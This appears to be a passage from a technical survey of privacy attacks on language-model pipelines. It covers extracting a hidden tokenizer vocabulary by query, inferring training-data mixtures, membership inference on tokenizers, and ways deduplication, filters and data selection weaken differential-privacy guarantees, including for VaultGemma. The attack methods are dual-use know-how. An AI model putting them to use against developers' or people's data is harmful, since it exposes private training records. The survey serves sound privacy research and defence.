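### Recovering a secret vocabulary

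If a developer keeps the vocabulary secret, an attacker may still be able to recover it through the model's *context window*, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. GPT-2's window is 1,024 tokens, and a system may cut off the beginning of a longer input.

To test whether a string is a single token, the attacker writes "My favorite color is red", repeats the string 768 times and ends with "My favorite color is". If the string is one token, the repeats take up 768 tokens, so the whole prompt fits in the context window and the model answers "red". If the string is two tokens, the repeats take up 1,536 tokens and push the opening sentence out of the window, so the model could answer "red" only by luck.

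To find the whole vocabulary, the attacker starts with the single bytes and tests every pair of known tokens, adding each pair that turns out to be one token. Every longer token is made of two shorter ones, so the search eventually reaches them all. Debenedetti and colleagues recovered GPT-2's full vocabulary this way, including the Reddit usernames, using 819,869,857 queries. About 21 million were enough to find every token of up to five bytes, so most of the queries went to finding longer ones. Working out how GPT-2 splits a particular text takes far fewer queries, roughly 30,000 per megabyte of Wikipedia, because the attacker can ignore pairs that don't occur in the text.

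The method suits a small window, because with a window of a million tokens, each query would need 750,000 repeats. But an attacker may not need the method, because some services report how many tokens a prompt contains. The Gemini response that Daniel posted includes such a count. The attacker could submit a string and compare its count with that of a known prompt.

Many developers publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate costs, though Anthropic published the tokenizer for its early Claude models but not for Claude 3. When a vocabulary is public, the remaining privacy risk is what it reveals about the text it was built from.

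### Inferring the mixture of training data

In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used merge lists to estimate how much of a tokenizer's training text was in each language or came from each type of source. BPE merges the most common pair at each step, so each entry in the list shows that its pair was at least as common as any other at that point.

Suppose that a tokenizer's training text was a mixture of English and code. Pair A occurs once per thousand tokens in English and five times in code, and pair B occurs three times in English and twice in code. If the tokenizer merged A first, then the share of code, c, must satisfy

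(1 − c) × 1 + c × 5 ≥ (1 − c) × 3 + c × 2,

which means that code made up at least 40% of the text. Hayase and colleagues combined a huge number of these inequalities and solved for the mixture that fit them best, allowing small violations because their own counts came from samples.

In tests on tokenizers trained on known mixtures of ten languages, the method's typical error was around a hundredth of a percentage point. Separating five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, was harder, with a typical error of a little over one point. Applied to commercial tokenizers, the method gave estimates of 99% English for GPT-2, about 63% code for GPT-3.5 and 39% non-English text for GPT-4o.

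These proportions may be trade secrets, but they don't identify anyone. They also describe the tokenizer's training text, which can differ from the model's. For the first LLaMA model, Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23% of the tokenizer's training text, while Meta had reported 4.5% for the model's. They suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture. Llama 3 reuses the first 100,000 merges of GPT-3.5's tokenizer, so a username among those tokens would be evidence about OpenAI's data, not Meta's.

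### Testing for a particular website

In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) asked whether a tokenizer's vocabulary reveals that a particular dataset was in its training text. They used 1.7 million web pages from 4,133 websites and treated each website as one dataset. They trained tokenizers on a random half of the sites, with vocabularies of 80,000 to 200,000 tokens to resemble commercial tokenizers.

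The paper's best attack on tokenizers works much like LiRA. The attacker trains 96 shadow tokenizers, each on a random selection of sites, and looks for tokens that appear only when the target site is included. If the real vocabulary contains many of them, the attacker concludes that the site was in the training text. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the attack had an AUC of 0.771 and found 34.6% of member sites at a 1% false-positive rate. With 80,000 tokens, the AUC was 0.693. A larger vocabulary compresses text better, but it also leaks more because it has room for rarer strings.

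That 34.6% is far higher than the 3.8% that Banaei and colleagues found through a language model, but they were trying to detect single documents, and a whole website gives the attacker much more data. In the tokenizer experiment, the AUC rose to 0.882 for sites with 800 to 1,200 pages. These results don't measure how well a tokenizer reveals one person's record.

### Why rare tokens give a dataset away

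*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) explains the signal with a simple model in which a string becomes a token if its count in the training text reaches some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100. A string that occurs 5,000 times on other sites becomes a token whether or not the target site is included, so the token doesn't show whether the site was included. A string that occurs 70 times elsewhere and 40 times on the target site becomes a token only if the site is included. The best evidence therefore comes from strings that are frequent on the target site but rare elsewhere.

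The model also predicts that the order of merges adds almost nothing once the attacker knows which tokens exist. That fits the results of Tong and colleagues, whose attack based on merge order did no better than guessing. The prediction is also compatible with the success of data mixture inference, because changing the share of code or French in a corpus affects the ranking of many common pairs, while adding one website barely affects that ranking.

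Jain and colleagues built an attack that measures how much of a site's text is encoded as rare tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000, it reached an AUC of 0.875 using about 20 shadow tokenizers instead of 96. At a 1% false-positive rate, it found 36.8% of the sites in the tokenizer's training data, only slightly more than the earlier attack. With the smallest vocabulary, it found fewer than the earlier attack.

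To defend against their attack, Tong and colleagues removed rare tokens, those that occurred fewer than 64 times in the training text. This lowered the attack's AUC from 0.771 to 0.717 and made the tokenizer slightly less efficient. Jain and colleagues then tested several defenses against attackers who know about the defense and adapt to it.

| Defense | Best AUC after the attacker adjusts |
|---|---|
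| Delete tokens that are distinctive of member sites | 0.694 |
| Delete tokens that occur fewer than 64 times | 0.761 |
| Delete tokens that occur fewer than 256 times | About 0.591 |
| Randomize the order of merges | 0.710 to 0.712 |
| Limit how much each site contributes | 0.725 |

Deleting distinctive tokens held the attack to an AUC of 0.548 only until the attackers adapted. Without those tokens, the tokenizer splits a member site's text into smaller pieces, and the attacker can look for this unusual fragmentation instead. Deleting every token that occurred fewer than 256 times came closest to stopping the attack, but it removed about 115,000 tokens. Limiting each site's contribution worked well with a vocabulary of 12,000 (AUC 0.523) but failed at the sizes companies use.

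Developers could also withhold the merge list. Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Train It and Forget It*, ran a Qwen model with a tokenizer that used only the vocabulary, repeatedly taking the longest token that matched the start of the remaining text. The model performed about as well as before. Withholding the list would make mixture inference harder, provided that the published token numbers didn't reveal the merge order. But it would do little to prevent membership inference, since that attack needs only the tokens.

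The more direct approach would be to add enough noise to the counts during tokenizer training to guarantee differential privacy. Jain and colleagues didn't test this. Tong and colleagues tried a related method that chooses merges at random, favoring common pairs, but they don't claim that it satisfies differential privacy. It improved privacy substantially only when the tokenizer became much less efficient. Even VaultGemma's tokenizer has no differential-privacy guarantee.

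## Does a differential-privacy guarantee survive the rest of the system?

DP-SGD's guarantee applies to the dataset the training program receives, which in a working system is the output of earlier steps. Suppose adding one person's record changes 100 records in that dataset. DP-SGD adds enough noise to hide one changed record, but hiding this person's contribution requires enough noise to hide 100. The stated ε is still correct for the processed dataset, but it no longer limits what an attacker can learn about the person's original record. Debenedetti and colleagues apply this argument to steps before and after training.

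### Filters that go back to the data

If an algorithm's output is differentially private, so is anything computed from that output without using the private data again. Because of this *post-processing* property, a developer can round a private model's answers or block swear words in them without changing ε.

The post-processing rule doesn't apply to a memorization filter, because the filter checks each output against the raw training text. Suppose two systems use the same DP-trained model, but only one has a certain private key in its filter. An attacker prompts both to repeat a 20-token piece of the key. The system without the key in its filter prints the piece almost every time, and the other never does. DP requires the first probability to be at most e^ε times the second, plus δ. Since the second is zero, no finite ε satisfies this bound unless δ is close to one. The filter's sensitivity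 is therefore unbounded, however much noise the developer added during training.

A differentially private filter would have to make random mistakes. If its false-positive and false-negative rates were equal, it would have to be wrong about 27% of the time to reach ε = 1 for a single yes-or-no answer. Each further query about the same text would use up more of the privacy budget.

### How much one record can change

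Some variants of deduplication weaken the differential-privacy guarantee more than others. The table shows how much of the deduplicated dataset can change when someone adds one record, x.

| Deduplication | The largest change from adding x | Records affected |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, keep one | x stays, or replaces an identical picture with a different label | About 1 |
| Exact, delete all | x stays, or x and its only copy both disappear | 1 |
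| Approximate, keep one | N records that resemble x, but not each other, shrink to a single survivor | About N |
| Approximate, delete all | All N of those records disappear, along with x | N |

So exact deduplication of whole records leaves the guarantee nearly intact. The attack that found 98% of members under exact delete-all was run on models trained without DP. DP-SGD would have limited that attack too, because the target's presence causes only one mislabeled copy to be deleted.

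Removing repeated runs of text is riskier, even though the runs must match exactly. In the attack on a patient's hidden diagnosis, a single medical form changes all k planted strings that contain the correct guess.

*Group privacy* shows what remains of the guarantee when N records change. Take a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, D_N, each differing from the next by one record. With pure DP, where δ = 0, each step along the chain can multiply a probability by at most e^ε, so

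Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(Nε) · Pr[M(D_N) ∈ S].

When two datasets differ in N records, the effective budget is Nε. If δ is above zero, the allowance for failures also grows with N. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this allowance exceeds one when N reaches 13, and the formula no longer guarantees any privacy.

### The DP-SGD experiment

Group privacy gives only an upper limit on the leak, and real attacks may reveal far less, so Debenedetti and colleagues measured the leak directly. They picked one CIFAR-10 picture as the target and added 256 near copies, using the hub-and-spokes design. They then made a second dataset that was identical but lacked the target. After deduplication with imagededup's default settings, the two datasets differed in 256 pictures instead of one.

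The team trained 128 models with DP-SGD on one dataset or the other, with a privacy budget ε between 0.5 and 6 and δ = 0.00001. The attacker tested whether the near copies had survived. When the accounting for DP-SGD gave an ε of 1, 1.5 or 3, the attack implied that the whole system's ε was at least 7.5, 17 or 22, respectively.

These are *lower bounds*, which come from the attack's error rates. Rearranging DP's limit on membership inference gives

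ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

An attack that finds half the members at a 1% false-positive rate shows that ε is at least about 3.9.

### Can 128 models support a bound of 22?

To get a bound of 22 directly from the formula, the attack would need a false-positive rate below about one in 3.6 billion (1/e^22), which no one can establish with 128 models. Even if the attack made no mistakes on 128 models trained with the target and 128 trained without it, the true error rates could still be as high as 2.8% at 95% confidence, which gives a bound of only about 3.5. If 128 was the total, with 64 models on each side, the bound falls to about 2.8.

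*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), which Debenedetti and colleagues cite, gives auditors a way to establish higher values of ε. Because DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, the method assumes that the attacker's measurements follow one bell curve when the target is present and another when it is absent. The auditor uses common errors to estimate how far apart the curves are, then calculates how rare the extreme errors must be without observing any. In one of the paper's tests, this method needed 1,000 observations to get close to the true ε, while the direct formula needed 100 million.

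With no errors, the Gaussian method gives a bound of about 23 for 128 runs per side and about 18 for 64. The published figure of 22 is therefore possible, but close to the highest the experiment could have shown. Debenedetti and colleagues don't state which formula they used.

If they used the Gaussian method and the two kinds of error were equally common, their three bounds correspond to error rates of roughly 21%, 6% and 3%, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Putting those rates into the direct formula gives bounds of about 1.3, 2.7 and 3.4, which are still above the stated 1, 1.5 and 3, but not by much. So the violation probably doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption, although the assumption does affect its size. The assumption is reasonable for DP-SGD, but Nasr and colleagues found that the curves fit less well when training uses randomly sampled batches, as it usually does.

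An attacker who sees only the finished model rarely finds even a small violation of the guarantee. When Nasr and colleagues audited models this way, with a stated ε of 8 and 1,000 models trained on each of two datasets differing by one example, their best lower bound on ε was about 1.6.

### Is the guarantee "completely" invalid?

The abstract of the side-channels paper claims that deduplicating before DP training "completely invalidates any provable privacy guarantees". DP is a claim about every pair of neighboring datasets, so a single counterexample is enough to refute it. The counterexample here includes 256 pictures that all resemble one target but not each other, which an attacker can add to a collection of 50,000. Such a set is unlikely to occur naturally, so the experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary person's record leaks.

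The guarantee still holds for the deduplicated data, and Debenedetti and colleagues stress that they found no mistake in DP-SGD's analysis. But the guarantee doesn't protect the person in the target photograph, because it covers only the training program's input. Delete-all removes the photograph before it reaches that program, and its absence still leaves a detectable trace in the model.

The word "completely" is fair for approximate deduplication when outsiders can add any number of records, because no ε fixed in advance would hold. It is too strong for exact deduplication of whole records, or when something limits how many records one contribution can change.

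### Accounting for the earlier steps

*Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) calculates how much of the guarantee survives in that limited case. Its bound depends on how many other records a processing step can alter when one contributed record changes, and how much it can alter each one. The total privacy loss combines the loss from the changed record itself with the loss from the alterations to the other records.

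The result is simplest for the Laplace mechanism, which protects a statistic such as an average by adding random noise to it. If deduplication can alter at most p other records, the whole pipeline's budget is

ε(1 + p).

With p = 10, the budget is 11ε, so a developer who wants an overall ε of 1 has to run the mechanism with ε at about 0.09. For deduplication, p is the size of the largest cluster of near-duplicates, or twice that if neighboring datasets differ by replacing a record instead of adding one.

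This is no better than applying group privacy to 11 records, because deleting a record counts as moving it the maximum distance. The method helps more when a step changes records only slightly. If the developer replaces near-duplicates with their average instead of deleting them, the budget becomes ε(1 + ηp), where η is the radius of a cluster. With η = 0.1 and p = 10, the budget is 2ε. Hu and colleagues also give bounds for some forms of private gradient descent, but their table has no deduplication bound for DP-SGD with randomly sampled batches, the most common form.

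The bound is useful only if the clusters are small. Hu and colleagues show that it is worthless on a dataset arranged like the hub and spokes, where adding the hub makes deduplication remove all the other records, so p is the size of the whole dataset. They call such datasets "pathological" and usually of no practical interest. That is reasonable for a hospital that controls its own archive, but much less so for data scraped from the web, where an attacker can create this arrangement on purpose.

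A developer could check for such a dataset and refuse to train on it, but the refusal itself could reveal private information. Hu and colleagues handle this with a procedure called propose-test-release:

1. The developer proposes a limit that the dataset should satisfy.
2. A program counts how many records would have to change before the dataset broke the limit, and adds random noise to that count.
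3. If the noisy count is too low, the program outputs nothing. Otherwise, training goes ahead.

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noisy count has to be above about 12. The test adds another ε to the total privacy loss, but it makes the guarantee hold for every dataset.

Hu and colleagues work this out only for principal component analysis, which simplifies data by keeping the directions in which it varies most. They say the same approach would work for other steps. For deduplication, though, it would probably let an attacker block the training run. A dataset with 256 planted spokes is only one record away from collapsing, so the test would almost always stop training, although the attacker would learn little about the target.

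Developers can also make the earlier step itself private, but this doesn't always give better results. On synthetic data with 6,000 dimensions, Hu and colleagues compared ordinary principal component analysis, with its extra privacy loss counted against the privacy budget, to a differentially private version that used half of the budget. The private version gave worse results than either the ordinary version or skipping the step.

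### Private data that only guides the selection

Private data can leak even when it is used only to choose public training data, as Wahdany and colleagues showed. When 100 private satellite images guided the selection, their attack on the final model identified up to 21.4% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. This figure partly relies on a shortcut, because training a large model for every trial was impractical. The team instead checked whether the selection step had picked the attacker's crafted images, and separately confirmed that as few as five such images leave a detectable mark on a model trained on up to a million examples.

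Removing the most exposed private pictures didn't stop the leak, because others became exposed in their place. Adding DP noise to the selection worked much better. In a test with 1,000 private CIFAR-10 pictures, the share the attacker found at a 1% false-positive rate fell as follows.

| Selection method | No DP | ε = 100 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the closest private picture | 98.4% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
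| Average estimated benefit across the private pictures (TRAK) | 100% | 33.2% | 1.7% |

An attacker who guessed at random would have a true-positive rate of 1% at a 1% false-positive rate. But at ε = 10, the formal limit on the true-positive rate is about 22,000 times the false-positive rate, so at a 1% false-positive rate the guarantee allows any true-positive rate, even 100%. The table shows that the noise stops these particular attacks, but a better attack might still succeed.

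*Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes a method, DP-MixMin, that splits one privacy budget, ε, between choosing a mixture of public datasets and fine-tuning on the private data. In an email-completion test at ε = 1, using 30% of the budget for the choice instead of 10% lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 17.97 to 16.78, although the results at 10% varied by more than that difference. On mathematical web pages, using 10% for the choice reduced perplexity by about 13% compared with an even mixture. So a developer can include the selection step in the privacy accounting and still get a useful model.

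### What VaultGemma's guarantee covers

*VaultGemma* describes training with DP from the start as "an end-to-end privacy guarantee", in contrast to the more common practice of using DP only for fine-tuning, which leaves the much larger pretraining dataset unprotected. The description is fair in that sense, but the guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, counted after sampling and packing.

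The sampling can include the same document up to seven times, though for most sources it is fewer than three. The guarantee applies to each copy of a sequence separately. By group privacy, a sequence that appears seven times has a privacy budget ε of about 14 instead of 2, and δ rises from about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Longer documents are also less protected, since a document of 5,000 tokens fills at least five sequences and so has a budget of about 10 even if it appears only once. These are upper limits, and the actual leak may be far smaller.

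Packing could also create dependence between documents. If a pipeline joins documents end to end and cuts the result every 1,024 tokens, removing one document can shift every later cut, and a guarantee for one packed sequence doesn't automatically cover that change. The VaultGemma team doesn't describe its packing in enough detail to show whether this happens, and it is hard to see how an attacker would exploit it.

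VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's filters, which remove unsafe text, some personal information and material that overlaps with test questions. A filter that compares documents with each other could cause the deduplication problem, but one that applies a fixed rule to each document doesn't, because one person's document can't affect whether another's stays. The VaultGemma team doesn't mention deduplication.

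The guarantee doesn't cover the tokenizer either. The tokenizer's vocabulary has 256,000 entries, more than any that Tong and colleagues attacked, and in their tests larger vocabularies leaked more. Any leak would expose information about the text Google used to build the tokenizer, which may not be the text VaultGemma trained on.

No published attack seems to have recovered private information through any of these parts. The team also tested for memorized text by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorized text, while every version of Gemma trained without DP had memorized some. This is good evidence about the standalone model, but the test doesn't cover the tokenizer or the steps before training.

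Newer DP work mostly involves fine-tuning or smaller models. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies DP to fine-tuning a code-completion model, and *DP-OPD* (2026) trains a model with 82 million parameters to imitate a larger one at ε = 2.0. DP-OPD's guarantee comes entirely from DP-SGD on the smaller model's updates. That accounting wouldn't be enough if someone had first tuned the larger model on the same private data without DP, since each update could then depend on every private record. For pretraining, VaultGemma still seems to be the usual choice. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026), for example, uses it to study how private pretraining affects factual accuracy.
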